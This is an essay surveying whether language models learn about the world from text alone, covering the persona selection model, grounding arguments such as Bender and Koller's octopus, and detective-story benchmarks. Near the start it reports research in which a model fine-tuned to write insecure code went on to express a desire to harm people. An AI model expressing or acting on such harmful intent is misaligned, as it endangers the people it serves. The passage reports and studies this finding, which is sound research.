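Early versions of this position were mostly about base models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend it to finished assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they credit Andreas, Janus and Shanahan, among others, for the general idea. They say that during pretraining a network learns to simulate a large cast of characters, real and fictional, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. In the eclipse example, the network can still continue all three sentences, but in conversation it now writes like an older, more polite version of the physics student.

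The best evidence from Marks and colleagues comes from training whose effects spread in unexpected ways. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, and in conversations unrelated to code, it began to express a desire to harm people. This didn't happen when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, although the code in the training examples was the same. They attribute the difference to what each example implies about its writer. Someone who slips a vulnerability into a customer's program is probably malicious, while someone who supplies one on request is probably following instructions.

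In another of their cases, a model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. Marks and colleagues interpret the bird names as evidence to the network that its character lives in the nineteenth century, so its other answers change to match. The result seems to strongly support the writer-model position, because the answer to a question about the world depended on who was supposed to be speaking. It also shows that the network had kept a fairly accurate fact about the period and used it to fill in the character.

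Marks and colleagues say that a strong predictor needs factual knowledge, logical reasoning and a grasp of common-sense physics, and that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires knowing how to multiply. They see modelling characters as one especially important thing that a model learns from prediction.

They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the chosen character explains. At one extreme, the trained network is still a neutral simulation engine, and any goals belong to the character. At the other, the network has acquired alien goals of its own and uses the character as a mask. Their evidence is mixed. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual formatting for a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as a line in a programming notebook and added a short block of file settings, as a good predictor of documents might. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given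 a text in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a plan for poisoning a city's water. Asked only to continue the user's words, it gave "heads", the harmless option, a probability of 88%, and "tails" 1%. Over many variants, the base model typically gave the harmless option a probability near one half. Later training had evidently changed what the network predicts even when the Assistant isn't the one writing.

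### Predicting what people say and predicting what happens

In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested that a network must build a world model to reproduce trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, disagreed. "You're mimicking things that have a model of the world: people", he said. A world model would allow a system to predict what will happen, and he thinks a language model can only predict what a person would say.

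The eclipse example shows why this objection is serious. After the flat-earth opening, training rewards a network for continuing with "NASA will say anything", just as it rewards the correct answer in the exam. Sutton said that language models have no ground truth, because nothing in their training defines a right thing to say.

Patel replied that next-token prediction does consist of predicting what comes next and then updating on the surprise, which is a fair description of training. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. His distinction is sound, but it is less sharp for some documents. When a careful observer records an eclipse as it happens, predicting the next line of the notes is nearly the same task as predicting the next stage of the eclipse.

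Sutton also said that a language model will not be surprised if something unexpected happens in a conversation, because it won't change as a result. Patel pointed out that models notice mistakes partway through a maths problem and start again with another approach. But Sutton meant a lasting change, which a network with fixed parameters doesn't make. Patel later summarised Sutton's position as a claim about continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use.

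A system can contain accurate information about the world without learning from events. A printed table of eclipses predicts them to the minute, years ahead, but it fails Sutton's test because nothing that happens in the sky will change the table. A network could fail in the same way and still have a good model of the world as it was when training stopped. A reader's comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* makes the related point that continual learning can be a property of a whole system even if the language model inside it stays fixed.

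Sutton added that predicting tokens is not a real goal, because it doesn't influence the tokens. That holds within a single training run but is less clear over several generations of models. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* describes a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. People repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on them. This influence is slow and reaches the world mainly through what people write.

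Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that we can't infer what a system is from the task it was trained on. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, he says, but a person working on a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. A child learns addition partly because only addition reliably predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". Alexander admits that this is oversimplified, but the child still learns addition rather than a model of the teacher.

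If he is right, the argument that "it only learned to predict what people say" doesn't establish that a network lacks a model of the world, and the fact that text describes the world doesn't establish that it has one. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network. Alexander's own example is work at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents quantities such as the number of characters so far as positions on a spiral in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating one spiral against another. This mechanism would be hard to guess from the training task, and it measures a property of the document, how much room is left on the line.

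## The case that text alone cannot teach what words are about

The spirals Claude uses to track line length represent a property of the text itself. According to the grounding objection, a network trained only on text can learn nothing beyond facts of this kind. It can learn in great detail which words go together, but not what any of them is about. If that is right, the dispute between the other two positions hardly matters, because an astrologer's beliefs are outside the text, just as the Moon is.

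### A dictionary and an octopus

The objection is older than language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own, rather than only the meaning people read into them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more Chinese words, so a reader could memorise the whole book and know which words define which others without learning that one of them means "rain".

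Harnad's solution was to tie some symbols to the senses. A system would keep iconic representations, which resemble what reaches the eye or ear, and categorical representations, which pick out the features that members of a category share. "Rain" could then name a category that the system detects for itself, and other words could be defined in terms of it.

Bender and Koller's paper on natural language understanding (NLU), *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), applied the argument to neural language models. In their terms, form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where a speaker can use the expression *e* to convey the communicative intent *i*. Understanding means working out *i* from *e*. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a particular window open, and neither the wish nor the window is a piece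 of language. An expression also has a conventional meaning that stays the same across uses, but a listener may need more than that to identify the intent. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that this means putting a hand inside the coat. Bender and Koller claim that form alone carries too little information to learn either intents or conventional meanings.

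Their best-known argument is a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands and knows no English, taps the cable. O is very good at finding patterns and eventually predicts B's replies accurately. Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

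This may work while A only wants to chat. But then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks what B thinks. O can't build anything because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It has noticed that "coconut" appears in similar contexts to "mango", and that B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller say O's reply would reveal that it isn't B. When they typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a model from 2019, the output was "You're not going to get away with this!"

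Current assistants give usable advice about bears and sticks, but that doesn't refute Bender and Koller, partly because these assistants have learned from more than text. Bender and Koller also claimed only that a system trained on form would fail a "sufficiently sensitive" test, and passing any number of tests doesn't rule out a more sensitive one that the system would fail.

The octopus is a poor stand-in for a modern network, though, because O has overheard two people's small talk, whereas a network is trained on text about botany, cookery and engineering. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text makes no difference, because people always find new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But they treat memorising as the only alternative to understanding, contrary to the compression argument for the world-model position.

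Bender and Koller described text as a projection three years before Sutskever did. In their version, messages are projections of speakers' intents, and they call reconstructing those intents from the forms alone "hopeless". The two sides share the metaphor but disagree about how much a learner can recover from text.

Bender and Koller add that children don't learn language from form alone. In one study they cite, infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. In another, Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Bender and Koller's explanation is that children learn by attending to the same thing as another person and guessing what that person means. The findings fit this explanation better than one based on perception, since television shows pictures.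 They don't show what a very different learner could do with far more text.

### Concepts, bodies and the narrowness of language

In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, the psychologists Lake and Murphy (2020) argue that words point to concepts, which connect to the world through perception and movement. Someone who hears "Watch out for the car" thinks of what cars look like, where they drive and why they are dangerous, and steps back onto the pavement. When Marjorie says she can't come to a reception because of Fred, her dog, she doesn't need to add that someone has to feed him and let him out.

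Lake and Murphy list five things word meanings must let people do: describe a scene in front of them, choose words to suit their goals, follow instructions, understand new combinations such as "apartment dog", and change their beliefs when they hear something new. They thought the language models of the time represented word similarity fairly well, but relied too much on patterns in text and too little on the desires, goals and beliefs that people express.

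Only some of Lake and Murphy's five requirements clearly need senses. A system without eyes can't notice that the knife on the table is dirty, but it might learn from text that sharks are fish, or that an apartment dog is probably small. Lake and Murphy were also judging the models as theories of human psychology, and they accept that a system can be very useful without being a good theory of psychology.

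The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argue more broadly in *AI and the limits of language* (2022) that much of what people and animals know isn't in words or symbols. On this view the limitation lies in language itself, and a system trained on language alone would fall short of human intelligence "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe" (quoted in The Decoder's *Why large AI language models don't lead to human-like AI*).

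In their octopus argument, Bender and Koller say that a text-only learner can't connect its words to anything, while Browning and LeCun say that much of human knowledge is never put into words. Sutskever's remark to Huang that colour does get into text, only slowly, answers Browning and LeCun's objection but not Bender and Koller's. Browning and LeCun's objection is also easier to test, and researchers have measured particular gaps in what text-only models know about the senses.

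### A proof about programs

A thought experiment can't show how much an ideal learner would recover from text. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tried to answer that question with a proof in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They started from an objection that Bender and Koller had already considered, that text can contain indirect evidence of meaning. Unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether other code works, contain lines such as `assert x == 3`. The programmer expects the line to be true, so it gives indirect evidence of what the code does. Ordinary sentences can also provide such evidence. "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" implies that two descriptions refer to one animal, and people presumably say such things more often when they are true.

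Merrill and colleagues generalise this into the assertion query, a question about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Their hypothetical learner can make any such query and always gets the right answer, which is far more help than real text provides. But after finitely many queries, it must produce a representation of each expression. It "emulates" the language if any two representations and a context are then enough to determine, without further queries, whether the expressions have the same value in that context.

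In a tiny language made of whole numbers and plus signs, "2+6" is worth 8 wherever it occurs. Merrill and colleagues call a language *strongly transparent* if every expression has a single value that it keeps in every context where it can occur. To label "2+6" in such a language, a learner can go through all possible strings, shortest first, and ask whether each has the same value. The first match is "8". The first match for "5+3" is also "8", so both expressions get the same label, which correctly records that they are equal. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the expression itself. Merrill and colleagues' first theorem proves that this method works for every strongly transparent language.

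This success is modest. The learner can identify "2+6" and "5+3" as equivalent, but nothing in the method connects either expression to eight objects. Harnad's dictionary reader could do the same with a perfect list of synonyms. Merrill and colleagues agree that if meaning consists in picking out objects in the world, a system without grounding lacks it by definition. They were testing Bender and Koller's stronger claim that such a system can't even imitate understanding.

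Variables break strong transparency, since `x` can be 2 in one program and 50 in the next. To show what can then go wrong, Merrill and colleagues invented a family of languages whose programs look like this:

```
def leq():
    return 5 < M
print(leq())
```

Any whole number can replace the 5. `M` has a fixed value in each language, infinite in one of them, and the programs never reveal it. The learner has to represent `leq()` well enough to determine whether it equals `True` in every program.

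Suppose the learner tries 5, then 100, then a million, and each time the answer is that `leq()` and `True` are equal. `M` could be infinite, or it could be a million and one. The answers so far are the same in both languages, so the learner must produce the same representation for both. But in the program that contains two million, `leq()` is true in one language and false in the other. The same problem arises if the learner tries larger numbers, so no learner can be right about every language in the family, which is the second theorem.

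The proof is sound, but it has less bearing on text than the paper's title suggests. It requires the learner to be right about every number, however large. If the numbers have an upper limit, the learner can find `M` by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty queries for numbers up to a million. The learner fails because it has seen only finitely many cases, and its lack of perception has little to do with it. Someone who ran the same programs and watched the output would get the same evidence, and couldn't tell a very large `M` from an infinite one either.

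Merrill and colleagues say their proofs do not cover natural languages, though they expect these to be harder to learn than code. They leave a version of the analysis that tolerates errors to later work. In 2022, Merrill and two other co-authors reached a more favourable result about entailment, the relation between a sentence and what follows from it.

### Meaning without contact

Bender and Koller's conclusion depends on their definition of meaning, and *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) rejects any definition that makes reference essential. People understand "justice", which isn't an object anyone could point at, and "aphid-sized accordion", which doesn't exist. Concrete words are also a problem for such definitions. A country could make its postage stamps of clear glass, or larger than a house, or sell them entirely online, and people would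 still recognise them as stamps. Nobody has considered all these cases in advance, so the meaning can't be a matter of knowing which objects the word refers to. The stamps all have the same role, which is that people pay for them to have letters delivered. Philosophers call the view that meaning comes from such roles conceptual role theory. Similarly, most people can't say what a force or a mass ultimately is, but *f* = *ma* still means something to them because it relates the terms to each other.

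On this view, text is a good source of meaning because the relations between people's concepts shape what they write. Piantadosi and Hill call text a low-dimensional projection of how people use concepts. They find some mathematical support for the metaphor in embedding theorems, which show that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system that changes over time from a record of just one dimension. Nobody has shown that human thought meets the conditions of these theorems, and Piantadosi and Hill use them mainly to argue that intuition is a bad guide to what a learner can deduce from text.

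They also point to AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data contained no zinc ions, but it often predicts a protein folded exactly around the place where one belongs. This shows that networks can infer unseen causes. But AlphaFold learned from protein shapes rather than descriptions of them, so the result doesn't show that text contains enough evidence for a model to do the same.

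Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus lacks reference, but they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, like colour, and think the octopus knows many of the other parts.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference, but deny that reference requires contact with the thing referred to. They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while a friend, Luke, sends the same words in a text message. The trail is meaningless, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke has read only that one false sentence about Peano, so everything of substance he believes about "Peano" is true of Gödel. If his beliefs determined whom he was talking about, he would be talking about Gödel and his message would be true.

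Following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a word's history determines what it refers to. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to him. This position is called externalism because it locates reference outside the speaker's head. The words in a language model's training text have the same history, so the model's words might refer in the same way, even if the model has no access to that history.

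The argument then depends on whether a model belongs to the community, which Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled. They allow that a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use the word as others do, and warn against holding models to a higher standard than children. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that externalism doesn't remove the need for an intention. A speaker can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing about its nature, so Luke's ignorance doesn't show that intentions are unnecessary.

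Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, disputes the principle that only something that has at some time been able to sense can think. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses. It could presumably do arithmetic, judge that it exists, and consider hypotheses about quantities related by certain laws. If it could also read and write, it could learn what "Obama" means from sentences about him, much as people do from newspapers. It would only partly understand "red", like someone who has learned the science of colour in a black-and-white room, and would have similar trouble with dancing and perhaps with space. In what he calls a brisk overview, Chalmers argues mainly that such a being is conceivable and that the known reasons for ruling it out are weak. He doesn't claim that language models think, only that their lack of senses doesn't show that they can't.

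### Reference and structure

These arguments conflate whether a model's words refer with whether its internal structure matches the structure of the world. Luke refers to Peano although his beliefs about Peano are wrong, so a word can refer without much accurate structure behind it. Internal structure also doesn't settle what a word refers to. Chalmers adapts Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its rivers contain a different substance, XYZ, which looks and behaves like water. Two physically identical thinkers who learn only from text, one on each planet, would have the same internal structure, but "water" would mean H₂O to one and XYZ to the other.

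Identical systems give identical results in every experiment, so if Chalmers is right, no probe or behavioural test can establish what a model's words refer to. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever write more bluntly in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) that, for questions about reference, "looking at internal computation structure is just wrong-headed through and through". The relevant history is mostly uncontroversial, since everyone agrees that people who had dealings with water wrote the sentences about water. The remaining dispute is about which conditions reference requires. Experiments might help with one of them, intention, but only once philosophers agree on what would count as an intention in a network.

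*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's argument that researchers should study a model's representations to find out whether they have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. Piantadosi and Hill likewise think that a model's training data and objective can't determine what it means by a word.

Bender and Koller imagined a test in which a model trains on English text and a large collection of photos, with nothing linking the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They thought it absurd to expect the model to succeed. But if the relations among words resemble the relations among pictures closely enough, a learner could match words to pictures without any paired examples, through unsupervised alignment.

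Programs were beginning to translate between languages without being trained on any translations. Bender and Koller granted that if these programs ever matched ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they added that accurate translation might not require understanding. The same argument could be made about pictures, so experiments of this kind can show how much structure text contains without forcing anyone to call that structure meaning.

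A match in structure also does not always show that the networks have found the structure of the world. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, survey evidence that text, images and brain recordings yield similar geometries, and relate it to Harnad's problem. They warn that the similarity could come from the methods that produce these representations, or from the fact that humans on Earth generated all the data.

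### Models that see and act

The objection was aimed at systems that learn from text alone, and the leading assistants no longer do. They take in images, and many can run programs and read the results. Bender and Koller allow that a system could conceivably learn meaning from form plus some kind of grounding data, to the extent that the data represents what speakers intend. A captioned photo of a coconut supplies part of what the octopus lacked, but less of the shared attention with another person that their evidence about children emphasised.

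Tools change the situation more. A model that can run the programs in Merrill and colleagues' family of languages doesn't have to work out `M`, because it can run the program and read its output. That output is still text, but it comes from running the program rather than from a human writer. This partly answers Sutton's objection that the next token isn't a response from the world. When developers use reinforcement learning to train a model with tools, the results of its actions also change its parameters.

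Chalmers is unsure whether image input amounts to a sense. It comes from the environment, but models normally process it in digital form, and nobody knows whether they experience anything when they do. He also notes that GPT-4 scored about the same with and without image input when OpenAI gave it tests such as law school exams, though the image version sometimes scored slightly higher. That might be because text already contains most of the relevant structure, or equally because law exams require little knowledge of how things look.

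LeCun, now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, hasn't changed his mind. In April 2026 he told an audience that large language models are not the future of AI. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart". In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, though, about half of the language-processing researchers who responded thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

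Models trained on pictures as well as text can't easily settle whether text alone can teach what words are about. An assistant trained on thousands of photos of coconuts may describe one perfectly, but that doesn't show how much it could have learned by reading about them. To find out, researchers have to study models trained only on text, or work out which parts of a newer model's knowledge came from text and which came from pictures.

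## Guessing the culprit in a detective novel

Detective novels are useful for studying what a model can learn from text alone, because readers expect the page to contain everything they need to solve the crime. In March 2023, Sutskever used the example of a detective novel to explain to Huang why better prediction means better understanding. The novel has a complicated plot, many characters and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together, promises to reveal who committed the crime, and begins, "that person's name is", and the model has to predict the next word.

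A model might do this by working out from the clues who had the motive, the opportunity and the poison. But someone who has read fifty of these novels can often name the murderer without following the plot. The man the police arrest in chapter three is usually innocent, and the culprit has usually been around since the early chapters. The right name could therefore come from reasoning about the crime, as the world-model position would have it, or from knowing how people write such books, which fits the writer-model position. (What makes it true that an invented person committed an invented murder is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

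### Readers who follow clues and readers who know the genre

*The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2026) describes this difference mathematically. It treats a reader as a function that takes the story up to a given paragraph and returns a probability for each suspect. It measures how uninformed a reader is by the loss on the culprit's identity, averaged over the ways the story might end. With four suspects and no information, that loss is 2 bits.

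Two of the imaginary readers use only the clues, meaning the undisputed facts that have appeared so far. The *gullible reader* takes clues at face value, much as Dr Watson does in the Sherlock Holmes stories, and in the extreme case relies on only one prominent clue. The *brilliant reader* makes the best possible use of the same clues, as Holmes does. Other readers also draw on things outside the story, such as genre conventions, the author's favourite tricks and the number of pages left. Real people, from beginners to addicts, belong in this group. Its upper limit is the *know-it-all reader*, who knows how likely every possible continuation is, so no other reader can do better on average.

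Next-token prediction pushes a network to use the author's habits as well as the clues, as a know-it-all reader would, since the loss is the same whether a good probability came from one or the other. Unlike someone holding the book, a network reading from left to right can't see how few pages are left, although the words "that person's name is" make it fairly obvious that the end is near.

Wagner and colleagues' main example is Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926). Dr James Sheppard, Ackroyd's doctor, narrates the story and helps Hercule Poirot investigate. Suspicion falls on Ackroyd's stepson, Ralph Paton, who needed money, had secretly married, and disappeared after the murder. The murderer is Sheppard, who faked an alibi with a dictaphone, a machine for recording speech.

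The gullible reader accepts the alibi and becomes steadily surer that Paton did it. Paton's secret marriage makes him look worse to this reader, who also believes Sheppard when he insists that he omitted nothing. The brilliant reader asks why somebody moved a chair and works out that it hid the dictaphone. The secret marriage helps this reader clear Paton, and Sheppard's insistence doesn't reassure them, because they notice that he hasn't denied killing anyone.

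An experienced reader might identify the culprit without thinking about the chair. Christie is known for her twists, and an unsuspected narrator is a good candidate for one. This would have been harder in 1926, before experienced readers knew the book. The two positions also overlap in this novel, because Sheppard is supposed to have written the account. A reader who catches his evasions is solving the crime by modelling a writer, though a fictional one.

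Wagner and colleagues prove that a story can surprise a reader only to the extent that the reader uses the clues badly. Suppose that by the middle of a book with four suspects, the brilliant reader's loss has fallen from 2 bits to 1, while the gullible reader's has risen to 3. The clues have supplied 1 bit of information, and the gullible reader is 1 bit worse off than someone who has read nothing, so the two readers are 2 bits apart. In general, the information in the clues plus a reader's extra loss from being misled can't exceed the gap between that reader's loss and the brilliant reader's. The gap is zero for a reader who uses the clues as well as possible. If the clues are enough to solve the mystery, the author can leave that reader unsure but can't, on average, steer them towards the wrong person.

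Charles Dickens died in 1870 with *The Mystery of Edwin Drood* unfinished, and other writers have since published endings of their own. Wagner and colleagues use the novel to illustrate the limit of the know-it-all reader, who knows how likely each ending is but not which one Dickens would have chosen. Suppose that 70% of the plausible continuations make one character the murderer, and that three others share the remaining 30% equally. The lowest possible average loss when predicting the murderer's name is 1.36 bits, and rereading the existing chapters wouldn't lower it. Dickens may have planned an ending, but we can't tell from any text which interpretation of the clues is right, so the best a reader can do is predict what people would write next.

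### What the simulated readers guessed

To test the framework on real books, Wagner and colleagues divided ten of Christie's Poirot stories and nine of Arthur Conan Doyle's Holmes stories into about 25 passages each. After each passage, they asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, which of four suspects was guilty. To make it play the gullible reader, they told it to treat the events as real, ignore the writer's interests and choose the likeliest explanation even if it was boring. The surprise score, which is the proportion of passages after which the model named the wrong culprit, was 0.642 for the Poirot stories and 0.342 for the Holmes stories.

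This agrees with the usual opinion of literary critics, who consider Christie a master of misdirection and Conan Doyle more interested in how the crime was done. It is less certain that o3-mini was reading naively, because both sets of stories are old and famous. It may have remembered some endings despite its instructions, in which case the true scores would be higher.

Twenty people also read eleven of these stories and guessed the culprit after every passage. They were right 75% of the time on the Holmes stories and 66% on the Poirot stories, compared with 69% and 34% for the simulated gullible reader on the same stories. Most of these people knew the genre fairly well, so their large advantage on the Poirot stories could have come from careful attention to clues, a habit of distrusting the obvious suspect, or both.

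The habit can also backfire. In Conan Doyle's "The Man with the Twisted Lip", the people did worse than the gullible reader. Wagner and colleagues suggest that they expected a twist and dismissed the obvious suspect, the beggar Hugh Boone. The story does have a twist, though, which complicates the example. Boone is the missing man, Neville St. Clair, in disguise. Both names were on the list of suspects, but only Boone counted as correct, so a reader who saw through the disguise and chose St. Clair would have been marked wrong.

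Wagner and colleagues could study experience more directly with stories that language models had written, because they knew exactly how those stories were produced. They had models from Google, Meta and OpenAI write 25-paragraph whodunits, each with a culprit and a distractor, an innocent character whom the clues seem to incriminate. To estimate the know-it-all reader's probabilities, they stopped a story partway, had the same model finish it up to 20 times, and counted how often each suspect turned out to be guilty.

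They then gave the stories to an "experienced reader", Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They told it that a language model had written the story, how long the story would be, and that the clues would point to the distractor until the end. In some runs it also saw up to nine earlier stories by the same model, but it had much of its advantage over the gullible reader even without them. On six stories by Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, its accuracy was 0.48 higher than the gullible reader's, while the know-it-all reader's was 0.54 higher and the human participants' was 0.35 higher.

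A simple rule can lower the loss without any reasoning about the crime. If there are four suspects and the reader knows that the most suspicious one is innocent, three remain, and the loss on the name falls from 2 bits to 1.58. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that a reader who knows the instructions may find the culprit without reading carefully.

The result varies between sets of stories, though. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the advantage without earlier stories was 0.40 on the five stories that people had also read, but only 0.13 on all ten. For a reader with nine earlier stories, Wagner and colleagues report identical figures for the two sets for every model, which looks like a mistake in the table. On stories by Llama 3.3 70B, the experienced reader had no head start. At the other extreme, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the culprit the same name in about 90% of its stories, so a reader could learn to guess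 that name without solving the mystery.

### What the name is worth in bits

Sutskever's argument depends on a predictor being rewarded for naming the right culprit, so the size of the reward matters. If it considers four suspects equally likely, its loss on the name is 2 bits. A genre hunch that gives the true culprit a probability of 0.5 reduces the loss to 1 bit, and reasoning from the clues to a probability of 0.8 reduces it to 0.32 bits.

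Those figures assume that the favoured suspect is guilty. Suppose instead that each predictor's favoured suspect is guilty as often as the probability it assigns, and that it divides the remaining probability equally among the other three. The average loss per novel is then 1.79 bits for the genre hunch and 1.04 for the clue reasoning. Reasoning about the crime still predicts better, by about three quarters of a bit per novel.

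A novel of 80,000 words has around 440,000 characters. At roughly 1 bit per character, close to the estimates of Shannon and Mahoney, the total loss is about 440,000 bits. Raising the probability of the murderer's name from 0.25, for four equally likely suspects, to the clue reasoner's 0.8 saves 1.68 bits, or about four millionths of the total. If Poirot says "mon ami" a hundred times, and knowing this habit saves a tenth of a bit each time, the habit saves about six times as many bits as the murderer's name. A network could therefore be hopeless at solving crimes and still have an excellent average loss on detective fiction.

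The culprit's identity affects much more than one word. It is a hidden variable of the kind described earlier, and it influences the text both before and after the revelation. Before it, a murderer answers Poirot's questions differently from an innocent person, and Sheppard's narration is careful about certain minutes of the evening. After it, the detective explains how the murderer did it. By then the name is in the text, but only a predictor that has worked out the method will expect the dictaphone and the chair. If the explanation runs to 3,000 words, lowering the loss on it by 2% through understanding the crime reduces the total loss by about 330 bits. The explanation is therefore a better place than the name to look for the benefits of reasoning.

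Loss on whole passages also reflects style, so it is a poor measure of how well a model follows the plot. In *Can language models predict the next twist in a story?* (January 2024), the literary scholar Ted Underwood used a method that avoids this problem. He took GPT-3.5 through novels about 900 words at a time, giving it a recap of earlier events with each new passage, and had it summarise the passage and predict what would happen next. He then compared each prediction with the model's own summary of the next passage by turning both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar sentences close together, and measuring the distance between them.

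To see whether this was related to human expectations, Underwood made his own predictions for 51 passages from two novels he didn't know. His errors correlated with the model's at 0.41, so passages that were hard for him to predict tended, though only loosely, to be hard for the model too. In Conan Doyle's *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, first serialised in a magazine, the model's predictions were further off at the ends of instalments than at other chapter breaks. The first instalment ends when Holmes learns of the footprints of a gigantic hound, which presumably makes the next three pages hard to guess. Underwood looked at seven serialised novels, not all of which showed this pattern, and admits that he picked this example because it did.

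Underwood's test mostly captures what happens over the next few pages. He points out that readers who talk about surprise often mean questions that run through more of the story, such as who the murderer will turn out to be. He also notes that a model may simply predict that the current action will continue.

### Culprit tests and the problem of remembered plots

Underwood also worried that GPT-3.5 had already memorised the books. He used a test by Kent Chang and colleagues at Berkeley, who remove a character's name from a passage and ask the model to restore it. A model that can do this for many passages from a novel has probably memorised it. Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4 had memorised many books in detail, and that GPT-3.5 was less prone to this. Across 25 novels, Underwood found no sign that GPT-3.5 predicted the plot better for the books whose names it restored more accurately,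 but he considered the sample too small to settle the question.

Memorised plots are a more serious problem for tests of naming the culprit, because the answer is a single fact that study guides and fans repeat. Researchers have tried different ways to avoid this problem. *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2023) uses short puzzles from a website. *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) uses published mysteries and cites Sutskever's conversation with Huang as its inspiration. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapts a board game, and *WORTH Benchmark* (Zou and Xu, 2026) tests models on two newly written stories.

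| Test | Material | Result for models | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del and Fishel, 2023 | 191 puzzles of about 1,200 words | GPT-4 solved 38% | 40% to 60% |
| Gupta, 2025 | Mysteries in the public domain | GPT-4-turbo 83.5%, GPT-4o 82.7%, GPT-4o-mini 74.1% | None tested |
| Leelawat and Griffin, 2026 | 11 cases, about 2,900 words each | o3-pro 2.14 out of 3, GPT-5 2.10 | Average 1.43, best 1.80 |
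| Zou and Xu, 2026 | Two new stories in Chinese | 31 of 37 runs on the second story chose the same wrong suspects | Not yet reported |

The scores in different rows aren't comparable. Gupta's are the highest and probably the least informative about reasoning. He expected the models to have seen most of the books, along with notes and blog posts about them, so he also tested versions in which he swapped all the characters' names with one another or replaced them with names from *Harry Potter*, Hollywood or Bollywood. Accuracy dropped when he swapped the names. For the famous names, he reports in the abstract that accuracy fell but in the results that it rose.

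A model could still recognise a novel from its plot after the names were changed. If the narrator of *Roger Ackroyd* were called Dr Potter, a model could still recognise the village, the dictaphone and the missing stepson, and remember that the narrator did it. Gupta also doesn't mention cutting the chapter in which the detective names the culprit. If that chapter stayed in, the model only had to find the answer in a long document.

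Models were less likely to have memorized the cases Leelawat and Griffin used, because the publisher of the board game doesn't put them online. Each case starts with an introduction and a list of places to visit, and the player answers questions about the crime after the introduction and again after each visit. There were 37 questions in all. Players answer in their own words, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 3, agreeing with human graders almost as often as the human graders agreed with each other. The overall score rewards solving the case and solving it early.

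The questions require more than a name. One question in a practice case is exactly how a man died. He has foam around his mouth, a puncture wound in his chest and a small red stain on his shirt, and somebody has recently bought strychnine and a medical kit. Strychnine is so bitter that he would have noticed it in his tea, so the murderer must have injected it. Working this out requires some knowledge of poisons, and knowing that the least likely suspect tends to be guilty doesn't help.

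GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 1.10 in this test. GPT-4.1 scored 1.45, about the same as the average person, and GPT-5 beat the best human player. Only five people played, all computer science undergraduates, so the estimate that GPT-5 ranks in the top few per cent of people is rough. Leelawat and Griffin give a 95% interval of the 86th percentile or above. They attribute about half of the progress during 2025 to a jump that came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, so the jump is weak evidence about what models learn from next-token prediction.

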